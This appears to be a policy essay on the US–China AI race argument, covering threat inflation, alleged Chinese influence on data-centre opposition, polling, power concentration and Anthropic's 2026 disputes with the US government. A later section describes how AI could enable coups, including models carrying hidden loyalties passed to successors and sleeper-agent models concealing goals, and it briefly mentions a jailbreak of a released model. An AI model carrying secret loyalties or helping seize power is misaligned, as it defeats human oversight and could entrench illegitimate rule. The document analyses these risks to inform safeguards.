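These two cases are most relevant if winning the race means supplying the technology the world uses. Solar panels and electric cars became cheaper as factories made more of them, and China had the factories, suppliers and home market to make them in large numbers. It could do the same with AI chips, robots or cheap AI services. The cases are much less useful for predicting who might reach superintelligence first, because that would depend on discoveries nobody has made yet.

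### Snyder's theory of threat inflation

In *Myths of Empire* (1991), the political scientist Jack Snyder offered an explanation of exaggerated threats. He asked why great powers so often expand until they provoke other countries to unite against them, even though this does them more harm than good. Part of his answer was domestic politics. A navy, an arms maker or a colonial trading company may gain so much from an aggressive policy that it has a strong reason to organize in support, while the cost is spread so thinly across millions of taxpayers that most have little reason to notice.

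Such groups also tend to know more about the supposed threat than anyone else, so they can choose which facts the public hears. They may say that the enemy is about to become unbeatable, or that little time is left to act. Several groups can then form a coalition by supporting one another's demands. Each gets what it wanted most, and the country ends up with a more aggressive policy than any one of them would have chosen. Leaders may come to believe the story themselves, or find that they cannot back down because voters believe it so firmly.

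Snyder's theory predicts the most exaggeration where a few groups control the information, gain a lot from alarm and can trade favours. It predicts less where voters who bear the burden have real power and independent experts can check the claims. It therefore implies that democracies correct their mistakes sooner than countries run by a cartel of generals and industrialists.

The missile gap fits part of this theory well. The Air Force had the motive and controlled the data for several years, and it kept dissenting after other agencies had accepted the satellite evidence. But the theory does not explain the original error very well. In February 1960, the main forecast for mid-1961 was about as high as the Air Force's, although the CIA had no missile program to fund. Analysts with different interests made the same mistake because they shared an assumption about what the Soviets wanted and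 had little evidence to test it.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* compares technology companies' lobbying to earlier cases of threat inflation, citing Snyder's work. The comparison is plausible for particular demands such as a subsidy or relief from a state law. It is less convincing for AI policy as a whole, because the companies disagree about chip exports and, since September, about how fast to go. Snyder would expect them to settle such disputes by giving each group what it most wants. A deal that combined chip sales for Nvidia, public money for data centres and weaker rules for model developers would be good evidence for his theory, particularly if they all defended the whole package as a way to beat China.

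### How AI differs from missiles

The government collected most of the evidence about Soviet missiles, but private companies hold much of the important information about AI. An American lab's advantage is mainly its knowledge of itself, because it can test its own unreleased models but has to guess what Chinese labs have not released. A lab that wanted to make the American lead look smaller could say little about its own best model, without inventing anything about China.

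AI is also harder to count. A launcher is either there or not, so everyone in 1961 could agree on what would settle the argument. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", and that tests of its abilities are imprecise and often inaccurate. Two honest analysts comparing the same two models can disagree about the size of the gap, and each can cite a benchmark in support.

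On the other hand, anyone can download many of the best Chinese models and test them, whereas no American outside the intelligence agencies could inspect a Soviet missile. An exaggerated claim about a publicly released model should therefore last weeks rather than the four years the missile gap lasted. Today's disagreements are also public. Nvidia and Anthropic contradict each other in front of Congress, whereas the Army and Navy's doubts in 1960 were in secret footnotes.

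Public testing doesn't help with a secret project, but satellites do, because large data centres are hard to hide. However, satellites may give less warning than they did in 1961. The Soviets needed about two years to build even their simpler missile bases, so analysts could use photographs of the building sites to estimate roughly when the missiles would be ready. China could switch an existing data centre from running shopping apps to training an advanced model without any change visible to a satellite.

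## Does the argument reduce scrutiny of AI projects, and does it persuade the public?

A false alarm lasts longer when few people can check it or are willing to question it. The debate over AI is far more open than the debate over Soviet missiles was, but critics say the race argument narrows it in other ways.

Residents of a rural county might want to know how much water a new data centre will use and whether it will raise their electricity bills. If it is an ordinary commercial project, they can weigh those costs against the jobs and taxes it brings. But if its developer presents it as part of a struggle with China, anyone who objects may look disloyal. That framing also gives the government a reason to decide the matter by executive order or in classified meetings, where residents cannot speak. Povolny (2025), in *Discourse About the AI Race is Devolving into Clash of Civilizations Nonsense*,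 complained that Americans had gone from discussing responsible oversight of AI to justifying the removal of safeguards.

After students jeered Eric Schmidt when he talked about AI at the University of Arizona, an opinion piece in The Washington Times went further, warning that China is mastering AI while America debates it. On that view, even a well-founded objection does harm because answering it takes time.

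### How an issue becomes a matter of security

Scholars of international relations call this process securitisation. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. Securitisation begins when someone declares that a threat endangers the survival of a state, or of something else people value, and asks to break the normal rules to stop it. The attempt succeeds only if the people whose support the speaker needs accept the claim. The theory applies whether or not the threat is real.

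A speech about China is therefore evidence only of an attempt. To show that the attempt succeeded, a researcher would have to find that the audience believed the speaker and that officials then did something the normal rules would have prevented. It would also help to know whether officials would have done it without the argument about China. That is hard to establish for Trump's 2025 order on data centre permits, because he had reasons for relaxing environmental rules that had nothing to do with China.

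Who the race argument has to persuade depends on who is using it. A senator who wants a new law has to persuade other senators and perhaps their voters, while a president can sign an order without persuading the public.

### Is China behind the opposition to data centres?

In May 2026 the interior secretary, Doug Burgum, said of local opposition to data centres, "It's not organic and local, some of this is foreign-sourced dark money." Technology investors were making similar claims, but Brumfiel (2026), in *The theory taking the rich by storm*, found that they offered little direct evidence.

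Kevin O'Leary, a television personality, is the lead investor in Stratos, a data centre planned on 40,000 acres in Utah. After hundreds of people protested against it, he claimed to have "irrefutable" evidence that the organizers were "proxies for the Chinese government". He later said he had no evidence, and he now faces a defamation lawsuit (Richards, 2026, *All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims*).

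On June 4, Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee asked the FBI and White House advisers to brief them on foreign influence campaigns. They said there was "strong evidence" that such campaigns were partly responsible for opposition to data centers. The reports they cited described shared funders, similar messages and similar politics. But as Portuondo (2026) pointed out in *Republicans probe China's influence in data center opposition*, the reports did not establish that foreign governments had coordinated directly with particular American campaigns. When a reporter asked Trump about Chinese funding, he said he wasn't worried.

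Six days later, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) provided better evidence of covert Chinese activity. OpenAI had banned a group of ChatGPT accounts whose users wrote in Chinese and posed as Americans. The users had produced comments and cartoons claiming that AI data centres were raising household electricity bills, and a set of probably fake accounts posted them on X with links to real news stories. OpenAI thinks the operators worked for a private Chinese technology company that had provincial governments as clients.

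The campaign had almost no audience. Most of the posts that OpenAI found drew little or no engagement, and OpenAI placed the campaign in the lowest category of a scale that measures how far such operations spread. This finding is more believable because OpenAI needs data centres and competes with Chinese companies, which gave it a motive to exaggerate the campaign's reach.

According to Walker (2026), in *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage*, X announced in August that it had identified 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, of which about 200, or one in a thousand, had posted about American AI and energy policy. X's owner, Elon Musk, has an AI business that depends on data centres.

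Chinese, Russian and Iranian media also openly criticize American data centres. Alethea, a company that tracks this criticism, warned that it could lead to stalled permits and abandoned projects. But the company told Richards that its analysis "does not attempt to measure impact." Richards found that most of Alethea's examples repeated work by American journalists and researchers. A complaint about electricity prices can still be true when a Chinese newspaper repeats it, and residents can check their own bills.

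The allegations about money are harder to settle. They centre on Neville Roy Singham, an American businessman in Shanghai who funds left-wing groups in the United States. In a letter, Senator Tom Cotton asked the Justice Department to investigate (Office of Senator Tom Cotton, *Cotton to DOJ*, 2026). He wrote that foreign-funded charities tied to the campaign had reportedly given more than $2 billion to American advocacy groups. He said a "significant portion" went to groups fighting data centres but gave no figure. He also noted that nobody in the network had been charged under the law that requires foreign agents to register. In July, six House members made a similar request. Their letter (Office of Rep. Gooden, 2026) cites a Fox News report that a grand jury was investigating Singham's funding.

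In *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role*, the blogger Andy Masley (2026) reviews the main reports and concludes that foreign influence has so far had a "pretty negligible" effect. He accepts that groups linked to Singham, along with many angry locals, helped to block data centres in one or two places. Masley describes himself as pro-market and has little sympathy with the politics of the data centres' opponents, so he has no obvious reason to defend them.

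The size of the change in public opinion is also evidence against a large Chinese role. In an August survey by the University of Pennsylvania, 61% of Americans opposed new data centres in their area, up 12 percentage points, or roughly 30 million adults, from February and March. Posts that hardly anyone read could not have persuaded so many people, and the opponents have plenty of domestic reasons, such as power bills, water and noise.

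Other Chinese operations may have gone undetected, and future ones may work better. OpenAI notes that in 2022 a Chinese-linked network attacked Lynas, a mining company that planned to process rare earths in Texas. Congress can investigate such operations without treating residents as dupes. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, said that Americans had "legitimate questions about data centers" and that he would keep looking into Chinese influence (House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar* (2026)). Cotton also acknowledged valid local concerns.

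Officials still sought to restrict data centres despite the accusations. In June, Portuondo reported that New York's legislature was about to pass a one-year moratorium on some of them. The president of Utah's Senate, a Republican, wanted one large project made significantly smaller. The accusations may still have harmed the people O'Leary accused and discouraged others from taking part, but nobody appears to have measured either effect.

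### Bernie Sanders and the Chinese scientists

On April 29, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders hosted a discussion at the Capitol about the danger that AI could escape human control. Max Tegmark of MIT and David Krueger of the University of Montreal took part, and two Chinese researchers, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi, joined online. The 75-minute event was livestreamed, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026).

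Before the event began, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent criticized Sanders for "inviting foreign nationals to tell the United States how to regulate AI", as quoted in Responsible Statecraft's *Sanders urges cooperation with China to avert AI apocalypse*. Doug Kelly of the American Edge Project, a Meta-funded advocacy group, said that Chinese propagandists were trying to stop Americans from building data centres and that lawmakers like Sanders were "walking right into it", Transformer reported.

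Some of the criticism raised facts that viewers would want to know. Fox News reported that Xue chairs an AI governance committee backed by China's science ministry and that Zeng has ties to it. Both may therefore have had reasons to avoid contradicting Beijing. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, told Fox that he respected Sanders's concerns but that Americans should not work through those concerns with the Chinese Communist Party.

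Other critics attacked Sanders's loyalty. One conservative commentator called him a communist who was looking to the Chinese Communist Party for leadership. Six weeks after the event, Cotton cited it in his letter about foreign influence, alongside the allegations of foreign funding. But the event was far from a covert operation, since the speakers were named and anyone could watch and judge what they said.

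Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, used the race argument without questioning anyone's loyalty. In March he called Sanders's proposed moratorium on new AI data centres "idiocy", arguing that it would give China an edge. His criticism was harsh but concerned the policy, and Sanders could answer it with evidence about the American lead.

Sanders replied to his critics that if Trump could sit down with Xi Jinping, scientists from the two countries could sit down together (Semafor, *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI*, 2026). By October, Bessent himself was saying that the United States would propose a system for the two countries to warn each other of AI incidents (Stan, *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*, 2026). Bessent could argue that a government negotiates on the country's behalf and a lone senator does not, but that would be an objection to who holds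 the talks, not to discussing AI safety with China.

The criticism did not silence Sanders. He is well known and has voters who like him to take unpopular positions. A young researcher who needs a security clearance or a federal grant has more to lose from a similar accusation.

### Suspicion of people of Chinese descent

Talk of an arms race can also affect people of Chinese descent in the United States who have no part in it. Critics who study anti-Asian racism argue that American news coverage often presents a rivalry between two governments as a clash of civilizations and treats these people as extensions of the Chinese state. They compare this coverage to the alarm about Japanese industry in the 1980s. In 1982, two white men in Detroit beat Vincent Chin, a Chinese American, to death amid anger over competition from Japanese carmakers.

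The evidence for this criticism comes mostly from close reading of news articles. This can show that hostile language exists, but not how common it is or how much it affects people's behavior. People can also criticize the Chinese government harshly without using that language.

The China Initiative, which the Justice Department ran from 2018 to 2022 to fight economic espionage and trade secret theft, is a more concrete case. Some of the threats were real. In 2021 a jury convicted Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer, of trying to steal aircraft engine technology. But prosecutors also pursued academics over undisclosed ties to China, and several of those cases collapsed. A judge acquitted Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, in 2021, and prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen of MIT in January 2022. The department ended the programme the next month. A senior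 department official said the programme had fed a harmful perception that prosecutors held people with ties to China to a different standard.

The sociologist Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022. Of these, 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers, and many had considered leaving the country. Frightened scientists may have been more likely to answer, and the pandemic had increased hostility towards Asian Americans. The China Initiative did not come from the AI race argument, so the survey is better evidence of what a security campaign against China can do than of the argument's effects.

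Driving away researchers born in China would weaken the American lead, since AI labs rely heavily on them. Labs do need protection against spies. They can limit access to model weights for all staff and watch for unusual downloads, which would also catch thieves with no connection to China.

### What do Americans want?

In a September 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 64% of American adults said AI was developing "too fast", 27% said "about right" and 8% said "too slow" (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

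Whether Americans also want to beat China depends on how pollsters ask. American leadership in AI is popular when the question mentions no drawbacks. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports a spring 2025 survey in which 2,000 people rated the importance of that leadership from 0 ("unimportant") to 10 ("critical to U.S. national interest"). Of those surveyed, 72% gave it at least a 6, and 37% gave it a 10.

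Support looks weaker in Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026). Pew asked 3,488 adults in June 2026 how important it was for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI. 43% said extremely or very important, 34% said somewhat, and 22% said not too important or not at all. The two surveys used different scales, which could explain much of the gap, so the gap doesn't prove that support fell.

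Pew also found that 36% thought China was more advanced in AI and only 12% thought the United States was. The public has evidently accepted that China is a strong competitor, even though American models are ahead. But this has not led most people to treat leadership in AI as a top priority.

People rate competing with China as less important than some other goals for AI policy. In the AP-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said so about protecting workers. Slightly fewer than half said so about competing with China.

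In the most relevant polls, people choose between AI safety and staying ahead of China. In April 2026, the polling firm Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters about stricter AI rules that might let China take the lead. Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that a majority still wanted the rules, and that more Republicans favored them than opposed them.

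A Politico poll in September had a less clear result. It found that 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but they were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind to reduce that risk (Goddard, 2026, *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*). The results probably differ partly because slowing down sounds more drastic than stricter rules. Both questions also imply that safety measures could make America lose its lead, which is doubtful for testing and disclosure rules.

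Other polls give respondents a cruder choice. In June the Center Square news service reported that 54% of registered voters thought data centres were not worth the strain on local electricity, water and infrastructure. Only 29% chose the answer that more data centres were important for national security and competing with China, though someone could easily believe both (Power 107's *Poll*). *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) describes a March poll that found more support for AI guardrails and copyright protection than for leading China in technology, but a coalition of artists who want that protection paid for the poll.

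### Does a message about China change minds?

Researchers need an experiment, not a poll, to find out whether hearing the race argument changes anyone's opinion. They have to show the argument to some people, chosen at random, and compare their answers with those of people who didn't see it.

GovAI, a research group then based at Oxford, came close in a 2018 survey of 2,000 Americans, described in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*. Everyone first read that analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning between the two countries. One group then read nothing more, while each of the other three read a short news article:

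- One article quoted a national security official and argued that the United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China.
- Another quoted Elon Musk and warned that an arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war.
- The last gave the same warning but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

Participants then said how much they agreed with two statements. One was that the US should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was that the US should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some American advantages.

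The article about staying ahead of China made little difference. Only the Musk article had a clear effect, reducing agreement with more military investment by 27%. Many people saw no conflict between investing and cooperating, since their answers to the statements about each were almost unrelated (a correlation of -0.05).

This is weak evidence that the race argument fails to persuade. Even the people who read no article had been told about an arms race, so the experiment tested only the effect of telling people more about it. With about 500 people in each group, it could also easily have missed a modest effect. If the answers had been a simple yes or no, a study of that size would usually detect only a shift of about nine percentage points or more, and a smaller shift can still decide an election. The survey also predates ChatGPT, and it asked about military spending, not safety rules.

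Newer tests measure which arguments people find convincing. In July 2026, the Rainey Center, a think tank, had 1,017 registered voters compare nine arguments for data centres in pairs. Its paper *Jobs Wins the Argument* reports that the jobs argument won 65% of its comparisons and the economic growth argument won 60%. The three national security arguments came last, and each lost more often than it won. In another test, the Rainey Center again found that economic arguments did better, but it concluded that the China argument "still carries real weight" and recommended combining the two.

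Such rankings are useful to campaigners, but people are poor judges of what would change their minds, and an argument that ranks below one about jobs might still persuade someone who hears it alone. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used a stronger method in seven countries, varying the features of proposed AI rules to see which ones people preferred. Americans favored giving authority to governments over leaving it to companies. However, the study did not vary the arguments for or against the rules.

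None of these studies isolates the effect of the race argument on support for AI regulation. A good test would show all participants the same proposed rule, add a warning about China for some and a rebuttal for others, and ask whether they support the rule, both then and weeks later.

### Scrutiny grew anyway

Scrutiny of AI increased in 2026 even though politicians and super PACs used the race argument heavily, which suggests that the argument does not reliably silence criticism. *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026) reported that Sanders and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, both appeared at a Washington summit on the dangers of AI in September. Sanders had arranged a private briefing for the next day with the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton for senators of both parties, according to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI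 dangers*. Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards for AI companies. Congress had still not overridden state AI laws.

Scrutiny might have grown even faster without the race argument. People had new reasons to worry during the year, as AI became more capable, its data centres spread, and the heads of the leading labs themselves called for a slower pace. The year's events show that the argument did not prevent a backlash, but they don't rule out that it had some effect.

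The argument may also persuade some audiences more than others. Trump rejected a slowdown partly because of China, although most Americans thought AI was moving too fast and 67% disapproved of his handling of AI. His supporters are more receptive than the public as a whole. In Pew's survey, 54% of Republicans and Republican leaners said American leadership in AI was extremely or very important, compared with 34% of Democrats and Democratic leaners. A Republican president who cites China can therefore satisfy much of his party without convincing the wider public.

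## Does racing to keep power from China concentrate power at home?

A president can act on the race argument without persuading most of the public, so it matters what powers he and the AI companies gain when he does. Advocates of racing answer that losing to China would be far worse than concentrating power at home, because AI could make authoritarian rule permanent.

Dictators have always needed other people's cooperation. Soldiers can refuse to shoot, officials can ignore orders and workers can strike. In October 1989, East German security forces did not fire on a huge protest march in Leipzig, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from a research group that studies the arrival of very advanced AI, explains how AI could remove this check. A ruler whose soldiers, censors and clerks were all AI systems would not need anyone's consent and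 could stay in power indefinitely. If that is possible, it would be much safer for democracies to develop such AI first and set rules for its use.

In a democracy too, AI could remove a would-be ruler's need for many people's cooperation, which is a check on their power. Elections, courts and a free press also protect Americans. Racing China could weaken these protections by strengthening a few companies, the president, or a small group inside a company or the government. Dario Amodei, who wants America to stay ahead, wrote in January 2026 that democracies needed "bright red lines" of their own to prevent "AI-enabled totalitarianism", as quoted in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

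### Companies the government can't afford to lose

Training a leading model costs so much that only a few companies try. The AI Now Institute argues that the race argument strengthens those companies further by attracting public money to them and making attempts to regulate them look unpatriotic. Once the armed forces depend on the companies' models, the government also has a reason to keep the companies financially healthy.

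Much of this dependence is recent. OpenAI changed its rules to allow military use in January 2024, and Meta offered its Llama models to American security agencies that November. In February 2025 Google dropped a ban on weapons work that dated from employee protests in 2018. Other governments are potential backers too. Nvidia encourages countries to build "sovereign AI", which usually requires buying many chips, and the European Commission has announced a €20 billion plan that includes data centres with 100,000 chips each.

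Large banks were in a similar position in 2008, when governments rescued them because their collapse would have ruined many other businesses. A company that expects a rescue can borrow more cheaply and take bigger risks, since taxpayers will bear some of the losses. If officials also believe that breaking up an AI company would help China, they will hesitate to enforce antitrust law against it, and smaller companies will find it harder to compete with it.

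No leading AI developer has collapsed yet, so nobody knows whether Washington would rescue one. The government has been willing to hurt companies it considers important. It halted Nvidia's H20 sales to China for three months in 2025, and David Sacks refused to support antitrust relief for the labs that wanted to slow down together. The AI Now Institute expected the Trump administration to want companies to act more in line with the state's interests in return for its support. A company that is well protected from regulators and competitors can still be vulnerable to the president.

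### One national project or several companies?

A government that believes one country can decisively win the race may want more control over AI than it has as a customer. It could use emergency powers to compel a company to supply it, classify the company's research, or run a single national project modeled on the Manhattan Project, as a congressional advisory body recommended in 2024. Secrecy would help keep the work from Chinese spies, but it would also hide the work from journalists, outside scientists and most members of Congress, so fewer people could notice if officials misused the strongest AI systems.

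Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares a single project with several competing ones.

| | One national project | Several competing projects |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Fewer systems to defend and more help from the government, but China would try harder to break in | More systems to defend, though the government could require strong security at each |
| Safety | No other Western lab to beat, though teams inside the project might compete | Pressure to cut corners, but also reasons to expose competitors' failures and sell safer products |
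| Lead over China | More chips in one place, but more bureaucracy and perhaps fewer new ideas | Chips stay divided, but more groups try different approaches |
| Abuse of power | Few outsiders with the skill or the motive to expose it | Competitors can expose it, and they sell advanced AI to everyone else |

Even with a bigger lead, politicians who had justified a national project by the need to beat China might find it very hard to announce a pause for safety work.

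Forethought also warns that China might respond by pooling its own chips, which could cancel out the American gain. Parrack's estimates of computing power suggest that this worry may be too pessimistic. If both countries pooled all their chips, the American advantage would grow from 3.5 to 1, the current ratio between the leading labs, to about 9 to 1. The American project might then do research three times as fast as the Chinese one, instead of 1.9 times. This is a real argument for a single project, provided that bureaucracy doesn't cancel out the gain.

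Forethought leans against a national project mainly because of its effect on power at home. A company that keeps its best model to itself loses customers to a competitor, but a national project would have no Western competitor and could decide who gets to use advanced AI. It would also work closely with the White House. A president has limited time to supervise AI companies and could control one project more tightly than five.

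Congress could try to limit the danger by letting many companies adapt the project's models and sell access to them, and by forbidding the project to lobby or buy political advertising. But a later government could drop these rules, and by then the project might be too powerful for anyone to stop. Forethought is far from certain of its view, which it calls a best guess. Someone who thinks an accident is the greatest danger, and that regulation won't stop companies from cutting corners, could reasonably prefer a single project.

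Another possibility is a US-led coalition of countries. Forethought has discussed a version based on Intelsat, the organisation through which governments jointly ran communications satellites. Member governments with real votes could object to an abuse of power more freely than officials whom the president can dismiss.

### How a few people could take control

According to *AI-Enabled Coups*, the people best placed to seize power with AI are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies. The danger comes from systems that surpass the best human experts at planning, hacking and designing weapons. The paper estimates that by 2030 a company might be able to run millions or even billions of copies of such a system day and night.

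The most straightforward way racing could concentrate power at home is through AI that is loyal to one leader. Suppose an army hurriedly replaces soldiers with robots during a crisis with a rival country. Its engineers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, but never settle which takes priority. Some robots might then carry out an illegal order that human soldiers would have refused.

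The loyalty could also be secret. The head of a company that had replaced its engineers with obedient AI could tell that AI to build a hidden loyalty into the next model, which would then build it into its successor. The army might eventually buy one of these models without knowing about the loyalty. Researchers have already built demonstration models, called sleeper agents, that conceal a goal until they can act on it.

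Finally, a few people could keep the most capable systems for themselves, perhaps by claiming that wider access would be a security risk. They could use these systems to plan a takeover, write propaganda or hack other people's military robots. They might not need to control a whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the forces did not intervene.

A race with China could make each of these more likely. Generals who fear falling behind have a reason to deploy robots before anyone has tested them properly. Secrecy means fewer outsiders can check a model for hidden loyalties. A project with much more advanced AI than China's probably also has much more advanced AI than the American officials who are supposed to oversee it.

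A coup would also have the greatest consequences in the country winning the race. If AI gave one country dominance over all others, whoever seized control of that country could end up ruling the rest of the world. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers whether the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice even without a coup, though it also allows that competitors might soon catch up and existing governments might cope.

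The evidence for all this is mostly reasoning, since nobody has attempted such a coup. As long as people have to run power stations, repair robots and deliver fuel, they can refuse to help. The plotters would also need AI that reliably obeyed them, which developers do not yet know how to guarantee. But if these obstacles disappear, they may do so quickly, so it makes sense to prepare beforehand.

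Forethought wants developers to train their models to obey the law and to refuse to help anyone plant secret loyalties. Independent experts should audit the models and their training data, and security rules should apply to senior executives as well as junior staff. Governments should buy military AI from several suppliers and make sure no one person commands enough of it to stage a coup. The report also recommends giving several independent organisations access to the most advanced systems. This is harder to combine with a race, because each additional organisation gives China another place to steal the systems from.

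### Why the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic

A contract dispute in 2026 tested how far a company can limit what the government does with its AI. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. Anthropic had loosened its usual terms for the Pentagon, for example by allowing offensive cyber operations, but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told the company to accept "all lawful uses" instead.

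Anthropic replied that Claude was not reliable enough to fight without human control. It also thought AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. The Pentagon held that commanders, not suppliers, decide how to fight. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, said the company had suggested that officials call it for permission when they needed an exception, even in the middle of an operation.

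He was also alarmed that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) links this to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Michael feared that the company might disable its software. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that he had no objection to that use.

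On February 24 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, gave Amodei three days to accept. If Amodei refused, the Pentagon would either name Anthropic a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The Pentagon was treating the company as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

Amodei refused. On February 27 Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Days later, he formally designated it a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws.

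In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on August 27. The law at issue concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a military system. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect, and Anthropic had no way to alter or shut down a model already on the Pentagon's systems. The morning after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal, which is hard to reconcile with fear of sabotage. Lin concluded that officials had illegally punished Anthropic for criticizing them. She added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

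The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. ruled the other way on September 25, by two votes to one, in a case about a broader law from 2018. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, quotes Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design". He held that good intentions made no difference under this law. Anthropic's lack of a remote off switch did not help its case either, because the company shapes Claude's behavior whenever it trains a new version, and the Pentagon will need new versions. In his view, officials had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions.

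Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress meant the law for deceptive and subversive acts, not for a contractor that openly enforces its own terms. She also warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk becoming the next national security threat. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

The Pentagon's stated reasons concerned control over its own software, not China, so the dispute is weak evidence about the race argument. It is better evidence of how much influence national security claims have. In April the appeals court refused to suspend the designation during a war, and described the stakes for Anthropic as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic estimated that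 it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars.

Anthropic had some power too. It could say no to the Pentagon and survive, and in May investors valued it at $965 billion. The Pentagon needed up to six months to remove Claude, and by April government agencies were discussing how to use Anthropic's new Mythos model. Even people who dislike the Pentagon's methods may worry about a company having this power. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute argues that no company should embed itself in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations".

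Anthropic did not have a veto in practice, because OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. Forethought recommends buying from several suppliers, which keeps any one company from dictating to the armed forces. But it also lets officials who dislike one company's restrictions turn to a competitor. A ban on mass surveillance would be much stronger if Congress wrote it into law, since it would then apply whichever company the Pentagon chose.

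### The June shutdown

The next dispute centred on China. On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public version of Mythos with extra safeguards against hacking. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to block all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. His letter said officials feared military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries could use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

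The order arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and took effect immediately. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company shut both models off for everyone because it had no reliable way to check its users' nationality.

The government believed that someone had found a jailbreak, a way to get around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the technique had revealed only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. It argued that no developer can yet make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so the same standard would stop nearly every new release. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release.

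Lutnick relied on a 2018 law that lets the Commerce Department control exports of emerging technologies, and an expert told Reuters the department had never used this power. Lawyers disagreed about whether the law applied. People abroad usually use an AI model over the internet while the model stays on American computers, so it is not obvious that anyone has exported it. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) found the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. The facts were hard to check partly because the government had not published its order, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) noted.

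The government lifted the controls on June 30. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Anthropic agreed in return to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with officials on rules for its future models. Anthropic also promised to let the government test its most advanced models before release. Lutnick kept the option of restoring the controls.

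These promises may be sensible, but Congress had not required them, and Anthropic made them under pressure. Bove (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and that investors would not like a business whose main product the government could switch off at any time. But Anthropic had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily, according to a Politico report that Bove cites.

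The government's best defense is that officials could not have waited months for a court to rule if a jailbreak really had let Chinese intelligence use Fable to attack American networks. Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law. The Senate bill that Ted Cruz was negotiating in September would partly provide this by letting a company challenge a block in court.

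The dispute also shows that fear of China can be a reason to stop American AI as well as to speed it up. For 18 days, neither Americans nor their allies could freely use a leading American model. That is three to six times the delay that testing and reporting rules might cause, though the comparison is imperfect because the order mainly affected customers, not research. The order also worked against Sacks's aim of getting the world to run on American technology. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power a "kill switch" and said Europe needed its own AI.

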